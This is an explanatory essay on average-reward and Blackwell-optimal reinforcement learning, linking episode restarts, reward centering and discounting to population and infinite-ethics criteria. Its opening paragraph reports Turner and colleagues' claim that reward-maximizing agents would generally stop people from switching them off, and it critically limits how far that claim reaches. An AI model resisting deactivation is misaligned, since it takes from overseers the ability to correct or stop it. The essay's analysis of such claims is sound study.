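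The word "most" depends on treating the reward for being switched off like any other reward. Designers usually fix it at zero. With ten other states to settle in, shutdown is then best only if all ten have negative rewards. If each sign were an independent coin toss, that would happen once in 1,024 cases, but it always happens when the designer gives a negative reward at every step.

Turner and colleagues suggest that agents maximizing average reward would generally, if physically able, stop people from deactivating them. This claim goes further than the theorem, which covers only optimal policies in finite tasks, and they acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. The theorem also concerns where an agent ends up for good. If somebody always switches the agent back on, "off" is no longer a terminal state, so the result about terminal states doesn't apply.

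### If episodes restart

In training, an agent that finishes one episode usually starts another. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) therefore distinguishes the task, which ends, from the learning environment, which is an endless loop of episodes. In Huang's model, the agent spends one time step in the terminal state, where it may receive a reward for winning or losing, and then starts the next episode whatever action it takes. The model requires every policy to have a finite expected episode length. This excludes balancing a pole without a time limit, since a good enough policy would never drop the pole.

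Let a cycle be one episode plus any pause before the next, with summed reward $S$ and length $N$. Over many cycles, the average reward per step approaches the ratio of expectations, now with the pause included in the length:

$$g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

In the running example, a pause of one step with reward zero gives the following gains.

| Stop after step | Reward per cycle | Steps per cycle | Gain |
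|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | **2.67** |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

The agent stops after the second step, whereas an agent that maximizes the episode average stops after the first and one that maximizes summed reward stops after the third.

The length of the pause determines how close the agent comes to either of these. Without a pause, the gain equals the episode average and the agent stops after the first step. With a pause of one to five steps, it stops after the second. With a pause of six steps, stopping after the second or the third step gives the same gain of 1. With any longer pause, the agent stops after the third step and still never accepts the final reward of −1.

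We can also describe this agent as maximizing a sum over a fixed time. In 12,000 steps, it could complete 6,000 cycles worth 5 each, 4,000 worth 8, 3,000 worth 9 or 2,400 worth 8. The totals are 30,000, 32,000, 27,000 and 19,200, so stopping after the second step brings the most reward.

Engineers often want to maximize long-run average reward. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Agrawal, 2025) describes games and robot tasks in which an agent makes repeated attempts and should succeed as often as possible within a given time. If a careful robot succeeds 90% of the time in 10 steps and a quick one succeeds 80% of the time in 5, then in 1,000 steps the careful robot succeeds about 90 times and the quick one about 160 times. Researchers often model such tasks with fixed-length episodes, but Agrawal and Agrawal note that the real length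 can vary a lot with the policy. They assume only that the agent returns to some particular state within a bounded expected time, whatever policy it follows, which includes fixed-length episodes as a special case.

The fixed total time also weakens the comparison with the average view. Parfit's strongest cases against that view add people who take nothing from anyone else. Here, a third step with a reward of 1 takes up time that the agent could have spent on the next episode. The closest counterpart in ethics is a world with room for only one person at a time, where each death is followed by one empty period and then a birth. If each person's welfare is 5, 3, 1 and then −1 in successive periods, then on the total view it is better to end each life after two periods, even though a third would still be worth living. So the total view also implies a version of Early Death when one life displaces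 another.

### When to leave

After $k$ steps with a total of $S_k$, and with a pause of $d$ steps before the next episode, stopping every time at this point gives a gain of $S_k/(k+d)$. Taking one more step each time raises the gain exactly when

$$r_{k+1} > \frac{S_k}{k+d}.$$

Let $g^*$ be the highest gain of any policy. The agent should continue if some continuation has an average reward above $g^*$. So when rewards only fall, it should leave as soon as the next reward is below $g^*$. In the running example $g^*$ is 2.67, so the agent accepts the reward of 3 and declines the reward of 1.

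Ecologists know this rule as the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. It describes an animal that feeds in one patch until food there becomes scarce and then travels to another. To gather the most food over time, the animal should leave when its rate of intake in the patch drops to its average rate across the habitat, including travel time. A longer journey lowers that average, so the animal should stay longer in each patch. Likewise, a longer pause between episodes means the agent should continue each episode for longer.

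A richer habitat has the opposite effect. Suppose that half of the agent's episodes still offer 5, 3, 1, −1, while the other half give a single reward of 20 and end. With a pause of one step, stopping the ordinary episodes after the first step gives a gain of $12.5/2 = 6.25$, and stopping them after the second gives $14/2.5 = 5.6$. The agent now turns down the reward of 3 that it accepted before. Rewards in other episodes affect whether a step is worth taking, much as the welfare of ancient Egyptians affects whether having a child is good on the average view. But the other episodes matter here because taking another step delays them, whereas having a child has no effect on the lives of ancient Egyptians.

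When the agent stops also depends on the reward for the pause. If a designer adds 10 to every reward, including the one for the pause, every policy's gain rises by 10 and their ranking stays the same. If the designer adds 10 only to rewards within episodes, the gains become 7.5, 9.33, 9.75 and 9.6, and the agent stops after the third step instead of the second.

In the earlier example of a bad episode, with a reward of −10 followed by −4 at every later step, the agent's choice depends on the length of the pause. With a pause of one step, the gain is −5 if the agent stops after the first step, −4.67 after the second and −4.5 after the third, so it keeps going. With a pause of two steps, the gain is −3.33 if it stops after the first step and −3.5 after the second, so it stops at once. The episode average also favours prolonging this episode, but the restarting agent has a better reason to do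 so, because each new episode opens with another −10. An agent that can't avoid starting again may do better to continue at −4 per step.

### A critical level set by the best policy

Maximizing the gain is equivalent to maximizing summed reward with a critical level of $g^*$ subtracted at each step.

The proof is short. Since $g^*$ is the highest ratio that any policy achieves, $\mathbb{E}[S]/\mathbb{E}[N] \le g^*$ for every policy. Multiplying by the expected length gives

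$$\mathbb{E}[S] - g^*\,\mathbb{E}[N] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}(r_t - g^*)\Bigr] \le 0,$$

with equality exactly when the policy achieves $g^*$. The policies with the highest gain are therefore the ones with the highest sum of reward minus $g^*$, and that highest sum is zero.

To find $g^*$, we can start with a critical level of zero, compute the best policy for that level, use its gain as the new level, and repeat. The table gives the sum over one cycle of the running example after subtracting each level from the reward at every step, including the pause.

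| Stop after step | Level 0 | Level 2.25 | Level 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 8 | **1.25** | **0** |
| 3 | **9** | 0 | −1.67 |
| 4 | 8 | −3.25 | −5.33 |

At level 0, the best choice is to stop after the third step, which has a gain of 2.25. At level 2.25, the best choice is to stop after the second step, which has a gain of 2.67. At level 2.67, the best sum is zero, so no policy has a higher gain and the search ends.

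The same subtraction appears in the equation that algorithms for average reward try to solve. In Agrawal and Agrawal's version, $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ measures how good it is to be in state $s$ compared with other states. Rearranged slightly, the equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \bigl(R(s,a) - g^* + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\bigr),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each step costs $g^*$, the reward that the agent would collect on average in a step if it acted as well as possible.

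Blackorby and colleagues choose a critical level on ethical grounds, before looking at the available populations. Here the level depends on the options. It was 2.67 when every episode offered the same stream and 6.25 when half of them offered a reward of 20. Subtracting this level also guarantees only that the sum and the average agree about which policy is best. They can still rank other policies differently. A cycle of 100 steps with a gain of 2.6 has a higher gain than stopping after the first step of the running example, but after subtracting 2.67 from each step its sum is lower, at about −6.7 compared with −0.33, because its small shortfall per step adds up over 100 steps.

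### Reward centering

Subtracting the average can also help an agent that maximizes a discounted sum. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose that an agent in an endless task keep a running estimate of its average reward and subtract that estimate from every reward it receives. In its simplest form, the estimate $\bar{R}$ moves a small fraction $\beta$ of the way towards each new reward:

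$$\bar{R} \leftarrow \bar{R} + \beta\,(r - \bar{R}).$$

This can help because the discounted value of a state consists mostly of a number that is the same for every state. For a policy with gain $g$ that keeps returning to the same states,

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h(s) + e_\gamma(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the advantage of starting in state $s$ and the error $e_\gamma(s)$ vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop through three states, A, B and C, in which the only reward is 3 for moving from A to B. The gain is 1.

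| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| 0.99, after subtracting $g/(1-\gamma)$ | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

An agent chooses actions by comparing their values, so only the differences between values matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are near 100 but differ by only one or two, so small errors in learning them can hide the differences. Centering subtracts the average reward from each reward, which removes the large amount that the values have in common.

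Naik and colleagues tested this on a queue where an agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. With ordinary Q-learning, typical learned values rose from about 5 at $\gamma = 0.5$ to 1,434 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and performance got worse at high discount factors. With centering, the values stayed below 0.6 and performance did not get worse. They also added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the number added, while agents with centering learned about equally well in every version. The choice of zero can therefore affect how well an agent learns even in an endless task, where it has no effect on what the agent should do.

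The running estimate measures the average reward of the policy that gathers the data, which is a problem when the agent is trying to evaluate a different policy. In one test, the policy gathering the data averaged about 0.5, while the policy being evaluated averaged 0.25. Naik and colleagues address this with value-based centering, which updates the estimate using errors in the agent's value predictions instead of the rewards alone.

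Later work supports the idea but adds a caution. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) applied value-based centering to several neural-network algorithms. In one set of results on simulated robots, reward per step improved by about 11% on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) argues that value-based centering can become unstable with deep networks, depending on how the algorithm calculates the prediction error. It recommends the interpretation of the error used in the convergence proof for small tasks.

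Naik and colleagues warn against centering rewards in tasks that end. If a robot gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so the robot has no reason to reach the goal. Including the restart in the calculation avoids this. If the shortest route takes four steps and is followed by a one-step pause with a reward of 0, the best gain is −0.8. Subtracting it leaves −0.2 for each step and 0.8 for the pause, so the shortest route has a sum of zero and a five-step route has a sum of −0.2.

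### From discounted sums to the gain

If we multiply the formula for $v_\gamma(s)$ by $1-\gamma$, the last two terms vanish as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\,(1-\gamma)\,v_\gamma(s) = g.$$

Multiplying the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$ gives a weighted average of the rewards, since the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1. For example, suppose the reward is 100 per step for ten steps and then 1 per step forever. The weighted average is 65.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 10.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.999$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average approaches the gain, which is 1, because the weight spreads over more steps and the share on any fixed stretch at the start shrinks toward 0.

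A second link holds at every discount factor. Let $d(s)$ be the fraction of time that the agent spends in state $s$ in the long run. If we average the discounted values with these fractions as weights, then

$$\sum_s d(s)\,v_\gamma(s) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the loop through A, B and C, the agent spends a third of its time in each state. The three values average 5 at $\gamma = 0.8$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ in both cases. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) explains why. If we draw the starting state in proportion to the time the agent spends in each state, the expected reward is $g$ at every step, so the discounted sum is $g(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$.

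The online notes *Sutton & Barto summary chap 10* (2019) outline a symmetry argument from Sutton and Barto's textbook for the same result. We can calculate a discounted sum from every time step in an endless stream of rewards. Each reward has weight 1 in the sum that starts just before it, $\gamma$ in the sum that starts one step earlier, $\gamma^2$ in the one before that, and so on. These weights add up to nearly $1/(1-\gamma)$ unless the reward arrives very early in the stream.

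Suppose that people at every moment care less about welfare the further in the future it is, and that a planner gives equal weight to the view from each moment. The planner then ranks endless streams by average welfare, however impatient the people are, because each period is near to some moments and distant from others, and these differences balance out. Discounting favours particular periods only if one moment, usually the present, is privileged as the starting point.

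The balance isn't exact near the beginning, because there are no earlier moments from which to look forward to the first period. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first period's total weight is 1, while the hundredth's is almost 10. Over a finite history, weighting the forward-looking view from each moment equally would therefore favour later periods. In an endless stream, the effect on the average disappears.

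Naik and colleagues show that not every discounting agent maximizes the gain. Their example is a choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose that either option brings the agent back to the same choice after five steps, so the gains are 0.2 and 0.4. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted value at the moment of choice is about 1.49 for the smaller reward and 1.22 for the larger one, so an agent that compares these values takes the smaller reward every time.

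Averaged over all five moments in the loop, the value is 1 for the smaller reward and 2 for the larger one. But the agent chooses at the one moment when the smaller reward is near and the larger one is far away, and the values at later moments don't affect its choice. It switches to the larger reward only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.84. Naik and colleagues conclude that engineers should use average reward as the objective in endless tasks, and use discounting at most as part of a method for maximizing it.

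The second link also requires a constant discount factor. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) warns that the link fails if the discount depends on how the agent moves between states, because some rewards then lose more weight than others. So averaging over starting points doesn't generally recover the gain if the discount factor stands for a chance of ending that the agent can influence.

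### The Cesàro average of endless welfare

Economists have applied the same criterion to an endless sequence of generations. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, considers streams $u_1, u_2, \dots$, where $u_t$ is the welfare of generation $t$, and ranks them by

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t.$$

This limit is called the Cesàro average, and it equals the gain of a reward stream with the same numbers. Nakamura presents it as a way to treat generations equally, which discounting does not do. Swapping the welfare of any two generations leaves the average unchanged. If the limit exists, the discounted sum used in discounted utilitarianism, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, also approaches it as the discount factor $\gamma$ goes to 1.

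The limit of the average doesn't always exist. If one generation has welfare 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the average keeps swinging between values near 2/3 and 1/3. A policy that depends only on the current state can't produce such a stream of expected rewards in a finite task, but one that depends on history might. Nakamura therefore also studies how to extend the criterion to all streams whose welfare stays within fixed bounds.

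The more serious problem is that a change affecting only finitely many generations has no effect on the average. If the first million generations each gained 1,000 units of welfare and nobody lost anything, the streams with and without the gain would still rank as equally good. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, make the same point about agents, whose average reward doesn't depend on anything they collect in a finite time. An agent that collects a reward of 1,000 on its way to an endless job has the same average reward as one that loses 1,000 on its way to the same job.

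Under this criterion, any permanent improvement, however small, would also justify any finite sacrifice. Raising everyone from 5 to 5.001 after the first million generations would justify keeping those generations at −100. If the time after extinction counts as zero, a billion years of excellent lives followed by extinction would score zero, the same as extinction today.

Nakamura accepts some insensitivity of this kind to avoid an impossibility result. The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking of endless streams can both treat any two generations impartially and satisfy the usual Pareto principle, on which a stream is better if some generations gain and none lose. A ranking is continuous if tiny changes in everyone's welfare can't suddenly reverse it. Other economists keep the Pareto principle and give up continuity or the ability to compare every pair of streams.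 Nakamura instead weakens the principle, so that it requires ranking a stream higher only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount.

The weaker principle does not cover gains that shrink towards zero. If generation $t$ gains $1/t$, everyone is better off and the total gain is infinite, since $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. But the average gain over the first $T$ generations falls towards zero as $T$ grows, so the two streams are equally good by the Cesàro average.

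## Blackwell optimality and bias

Long-run average reward, or gain, does not depend on the rewards an agent collects in any finite period. A natural fix is to rank policies by gain first and break ties by the rewards collected along the way. Discounted sums already rank policies this way when the discount factor is close enough to 1. Economists have used the same idea to rank infinite streams of welfare.

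### Gain first, then bias

The formula behind reward centering splits a policy's discounted value into $g/(1-\gamma)$, a term $h(s)$ for the starting state, and a remainder that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In a finite task, the same split holds for every policy that depends only on the current state, although the gain $g(s)$ may then vary with the starting state. The middle term is the bias, written $b(s)$ from here on. It is the total amount by which the rewards exceed the gain:

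$$b(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(r_t - g(s))\Bigr].$$

A stream with a reward of 100 per step for the first thousand steps and 1 per step forever after has a gain of 1 and a bias of $1{,}000 \times 99 = 99{,}000$. A stream with a reward of 1 at every step has the same gain but a bias of zero.

When the running total never settles, the bias is its average over time. In the loop through A, B and C, where the only reward is 3 for leaving A, the rewards minus the gain are 2, −1, −1, repeating. Starting from A, the running total goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, so the bias of A is 1.

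Now suppose one policy's gain is higher than another's by 0.001, but its bias is lower by 1,000. Ignoring the remainders, its discounted value is higher by

$$\frac{0.001}{1-\gamma} - 1{,}000,$$

which is positive once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.999999. However large the difference in bias, a difference in gain outweighs it when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Adding bias to the criterion therefore doesn't remove the objection that any permanent improvement justifies any finite sacrifice. It only decides between policies with the same gain.

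When the running example repeated with a pause of six steps, stopping after the second step and stopping after the third tied at a gain of 1. Their biases from the start of an episode are 3.125 and about 3.44, so an agent that breaks ties by bias takes the third step.

Policies can tie on bias too, and finer terms then matter. The full expansion is neatest in terms of the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

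$$v_\gamma = (1+\rho)\Bigl(\frac{g}{\rho} + b + \rho\, b_1 + \rho^2 b_2 + \dots\Bigr).$$

Each term becomes negligible beside the one before it, so we can compare policies the way a dictionary orders words, looking at a later term only when all the earlier ones are equal. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define $b_1$ as the bias that the policy would have if the reward in each state were $-b(s)$. For an episode followed by zeros, this works out to

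$$b_1 = -(r_0 + 2r_1 + 3r_2 + \dots),$$

so between two episodes with the same total, $b_1$ favours the one whose positive rewards come earlier.

### Optimal at every factor near 1

In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned this ordering into a family of criteria. A policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal if, for every other policy $\pi$ and every starting state,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{v_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) - v_\gamma^{\pi}(s)}{(1-\gamma)^n} \ge 0, \qquad n = -1, 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

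At $n=-1$, the formula multiplies the difference by $1-\gamma$, which leaves only the gain. At $n=0$, the bias also counts, and each higher level adds one more term. A policy optimal at one level is also optimal at every lower level.

A policy that is optimal at every level is Blackwell optimal. Equivalently, it is best in every state whenever the discount factor is close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

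Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof. A policy's discounted value from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two such ratios is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. Because there are finitely many states and finitely many policies that fix one action per state, some discount factor below 1 is larger than all of these isolated zeros. Above it, the ranking of these policies from each state doesn't change, so a policy that is best there remains best as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

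The proof can fail with infinitely many states, and *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) points to counterexamples. A simple one is an agent that can wait as long as it likes and receives $2 - 1/k$ if it stops after $k$ steps. The best wait is 7 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 71 steps at $\gamma = 0.9999$. It keeps growing as $\gamma$ rises, so no policy is best at every discount factor near 1.

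### Two routes with the same total

Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example that shows why bias may not be enough. Two policies take different routes from the first state to a terminal state, and both collect a total reward of 2. Their description would fit, for example, a direct route that gives 2 at once and another route that gives 1 in each of two steps.

| | Direct route | Two-step route |
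|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 2 | 1, 1 |
| Gain | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 2 | 2 |
| Next term, $b_1$ | **−2** | −3 |
| Discounted sum | **2** | $1+\gamma$ |

The discounted sums differ by $1-\gamma$. At $n=0$, this difference goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so both policies are 0-discount optimal. At $n=1$, Veinott's formula divides the difference by $1-\gamma$, which leaves 1, so only the direct route is 1-discount optimal. It is also the only Blackwell optimal policy, since 2 is greater than $1+\gamma$ at every discount factor below 1.

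### When an episode ends in zeros

When an episode ends in a state with reward zero forever, its gain is zero. Subtracting the gain from each reward then changes nothing, so the bias equals the summed reward, as it does for both routes. In the running example, the biases for the four stopping points are 5, 8, 9 and 8. Stopping after the third step is therefore the only bias-optimal choice, and it is also Blackwell optimal.

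The choice of zero therefore matters as much here as for summed reward, and long, dull episodes can again score higher than short, excellent ones.

Blackwell optimality differs from summed reward only when totals are equal. Suppose an agent can stop now or accept two more rewards, 1 and then −1. The total is the same either way, but continuing has a discounted value of $1-\gamma$, so the Blackwell optimal policy continues. If the rewards come in the opposite order, the discounted value is $\gamma - 1$, and the policy stops. In welfare terms, Blackwell optimality favours prolonging a life by a good year followed by an equally bad one, but not if the bad year comes first.

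### Limit-discounted utilitarianism

Economists who want to treat generations equally face the same question of where in this hierarchy to stop. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, compare endless streams $u = (u_1, u_2, \dots)$, where $u_t$ is the welfare of generation $t$. On their view, stream $u$ is at least as good as stream $v$ exactly when

$$\liminf_{\gamma\to1}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}(u_t - v_t) \ge 0.$$

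"Lim inf" means the lowest value that the sum keeps coming back to as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the sum settles on a single value, the lim inf is that value.

This is Veinott's comparison at $n=0$, because the difference is not divided by a power of $1-\gamma$. Limit-discounted utilitarianism therefore corresponds to bias optimality. When two streams come from policies with different gains, the sum goes to plus or minus infinity and the stream with the higher gain ranks higher, while bias decides the ranking when the gains are equal, with higher bias being better.

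Blackwell optimality can rank two streams that limit-discounted utilitarianism treats as equally good. Suppose one stream gives a benefit of 2 now, another gives the same benefit one step later, and both are zero otherwise. The discounted difference is $2 - 2\gamma$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so limit-discounted utilitarianism is indifferent between them. But the difference is positive at every discount factor below 1, so Blackwell optimality prefers the earlier benefit.

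That preference is a convenient tie-breaker for an engineer because it gets tasks finished sooner, but an impartialist like Ramsey would object to favoring earlier welfare even slightly. Limit-discounted utilitarianism avoids the preference, because swapping the welfare of any two generations never changes the ranking. Unlike the Cesàro average, it also satisfies the usual Pareto principle. If the first million generations each gain 1,000 and nobody loses anything, the new stream is better by a billion.

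Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion, however, leaves some pairs of streams unranked. They note that the same is true of every explicitly describable ranking that is transitive, satisfies the Pareto principle and treats any two generations alike. They argue that theirs leaves fewer pairs unranked than earlier criteria, such as the overtaking criterion that Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965. Under the overtaking criterion, $u$ is at least as good as $v$ if, from some time onwards, the running total of $u$ is never below that of $v$. The table gives the better stream in four comparisons. Its last column shows which stream has the higher discounted sum at every discount factor close enough to 1.

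| First stream | Second stream | Long-run average | Overtaking | Limit-discounted | Every $\gamma$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 0, … | equal | equal | equal | first |
| ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 0, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | equal | first | equal | first |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | equal | first | first | first |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | ¼, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | equal | no ranking | first | first |

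In the second row, both streams sum to 1, but the delayed stream's running total is always slightly behind. The overtaking criterion therefore ranks the delayed stream lower, even though the gap shrinks to zero. In the last row, the first stream's running total is alternately ¾ above and ¼ below the other's, so neither stream stays ahead.

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that if overtaking ranks one stream at least as high as another, so does limit-discounted utilitarianism. The second row shows that a strict preference under overtaking can become a tie under limit-discounted utilitarianism.

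### The price of a postponement

The last two rows of the table compare a stream with a delayed copy of itself. How much would society need in the first period to make up for the delay?

Let $V_\gamma$ be the discounted sum of $u$, and suppose we insert a single period with welfare $c$ at the start. The new stream has a discounted sum of $c + \gamma V_\gamma$, so the delay costs

$$V_\gamma - (c + \gamma V_\gamma) = (1-\gamma)V_\gamma - c.$$

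As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma$ approaches the long-run average of $u$, if that average exists. The delay is therefore neutral exactly when $c$ equals the average. Jonsson and Voorneveld call this the Compensation Principle. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of ½, so a delay compensated by only ¼ leaves society worse off.

They also reach this figure without discounting. Suppose that adding the same first period to two streams never changes their ranking, and that when two streams differ in only finitely many periods, the one with the higher total over those periods is better. Take a stream that alternates between $a$ and $b$, and suppose that inserting $c$ at the start makes it neither better nor worse. Inserting $c$ twice is then neutral too. The stream with two insertions differs from the original only in its first two periods, which hold $c, c$ instead of $a, b$.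 Since the two streams are equally good, $2c$ must equal $a+b$, so $c$ is the average of $a$ and $b$.

This also explains why an agent that maximizes average reward subtracts $g^*$ for each step. Spending a step on something else delays the rest of an endless stream of rewards, and the loss from that delay is the stream's long-run average. A finite life followed by zeros has a long-run average of zero, so delaying it loses nothing, and the benefit of 2 is worth the same one step later.

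If a stream's average doesn't exist, there may be no definite amount that exactly compensates for postponing it. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a stream that is 0 in periods 1, 2–3, 6–11, 24–47 and so on, with each block starting at a factorial, and 1 in all other periods. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma$ keeps oscillating between ¾ and 1. Postponing this stream in return for 0.9 is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as leaving it alone.

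### Streams that a finite task can produce

Limit-discounted utilitarianism leaves some pairs of streams unranked. But *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, reports a result by Adam Jonsson that it can compare any two streams of expected reward produced in a finite task by policies that depend only on the current state. According to the post, Jonsson's paper doesn't state this outright, but it follows from one of his proofs, and he confirmed it by email.

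The result also follows from the fact that underlies Blackwell's theorem, which is that the difference between two policies' discounted values is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, such a ratio either converges to a finite limit or goes to plus or minus infinity.

The post argues that these may be the only streams a decision-maker needs to compare, since a brain has finitely many neurons and so perhaps finitely many states. It acknowledges that this argument is not Jonsson's, and raises the concern that a finite task has fixed rewards, whereas we might learn that insects are more conscious than we thought. One commenter suggests adding the agent's beliefs about the rewards to the state. This is a standard method, but there are usually infinitely many possible beliefs, so the result no longer applies automatically.

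The restriction to policies that depend only on the current state is also necessary. Without it, an agent with one state and two actions, worth 0 and 1, could produce the stream with factorial blocks by counting its steps.

Readers raised three other objections. One was that the order of the terms matters, since rearranging 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … lowers the average from ½ to ⅓. Moments of time have a natural order, but infinitely many people spread through space do not. The author replied that any ranking that ignores order must give up the Pareto principle. The dependence on order still limits the method, but not for an agent whose rewards come one after another.

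Another reader objected that discounting makes everything after some date practically irrelevant. That is true of any fixed discount factor, but here the factor goes to 1, so that date moves later without limit, as the author explained in a correction.

The third objection concerned the author's hope that this method, or one like it, could compare any two sequences that a computer can generate. A reader offered a proof that no algorithm could do so without violating a weak form of the Pareto principle. The author doubted the proof and asked about it on a mathematics site, where someone rejected it but proved that no computable ordering of all infinite sequences of whole numbers respects Pareto. Limit-discounted utilitarianism itself can't compare every pair of sequences that a computer can generate. A short program can print the stream with factorial blocks, and the method can't rank that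 stream against its delayed copy with 0.9 in front.

### How close to 1 is close enough

A designer who knew the discount factor at which the last tie between policies occurs could find a Blackwell optimal policy by training on an ordinary discounted sum with any higher factor. But that factor can be very close to 1, and it depends on details of the task that the designer may not know.

In an example from Denis (2019), *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can stay where it is for a small reward $\varepsilon$ per step, or walk $H$ steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Walking has the higher discounted value only if $\gamma^H > \varepsilon$, so $\gamma$ must exceed $\varepsilon^{1/H}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold is about 0.63 for a walk of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 and 0.9954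 for 1,000.

Denis adds that knowing the threshold may not be enough. Just above it, staying and walking have almost the same value, so an algorithm that only guarantees a value close to the best may choose to stay. The agent then gets a gain of 0.01 instead of 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik found a subtler problem with how researchers had defined the threshold. In their example, an agent chooses among three sequences of rewards.

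| Rewards | Discounted sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0, 6, −8 | $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$ | −2 |
| 0, 8/3, −16/9 | $\tfrac83\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$ | 8/9 |

The first option is Blackwell optimal. The second beats it for discount factors between ¼ and ½, but from ½ onwards no option beats the first. At ¾, however, the third option ties with it, as both have a discounted sum of exactly 1. An algorithm run at that factor could return the third option, which isn't Blackwell optimal, so the safe threshold is ¾, not ½. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked this distinction.

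They also derive a general bound on the safe threshold $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ that makes no assumptions about how the states connect. Suppose the task has $|S|$ states, and we can write every probability and reward as a fraction with denominator $m$, where no reward's numerator exceeds $r_\infty$ in size. Then

$$\gamma_{\text{bw}} < 1 - \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N},$$

with $N = 2|S|-1$ and $L = 2|S|\,r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\,4^{|S|}$. The proof treats each tie between two policies as a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The number 1 is always another root, and a theorem from number theory limits how close together two different roots can be.

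For the three-state example with rewards of 1 and 2, this bound gives a safe discount factor about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$ below 1, which standard double-precision arithmetic would round to exactly 1. The true threshold in this example is zero. The bound still has theoretical value, because it implies that methods based on linear programming can find a Blackwell optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description.

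Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a very high discount factor also has a practical drawback. The finer terms in the expansion shrink as $\gamma$ rises, so rounding errors can hide them. At $\gamma = 0.999999$, the direct route has a value of 2 and the two-step route has a value of 1.999999. A designer who raises $\gamma$ further may get a policy that is optimal only in gain or bias.

In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state. This improves the bound by reducing the degree of the polynomials from $2|S|-1$ to at most $|S|-1$. They also construct tasks that need polynomials of this degree.

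One of their tasks has ten states, and its costs are restated here as negative rewards. At home, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or set out for a reward of −3. If it sets out, it must pass nine stages in a row, each with probability 1/10, and any failure sends it home. After the last stage, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Each attempt has a one in a billion chance of success, so a discounting agent sets out only if $\gamma$ is within about $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ of 1.

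The Blackwell optimal policy is to keep trying, with an expected total penalty of 3 billion. The forum post lists fanaticism, the tendency of tiny chances of infinite value to outweigh everything else, among the remaining problems for infinite ethics. Fanaticism appears in this task even though the agent knows all the probabilities exactly.

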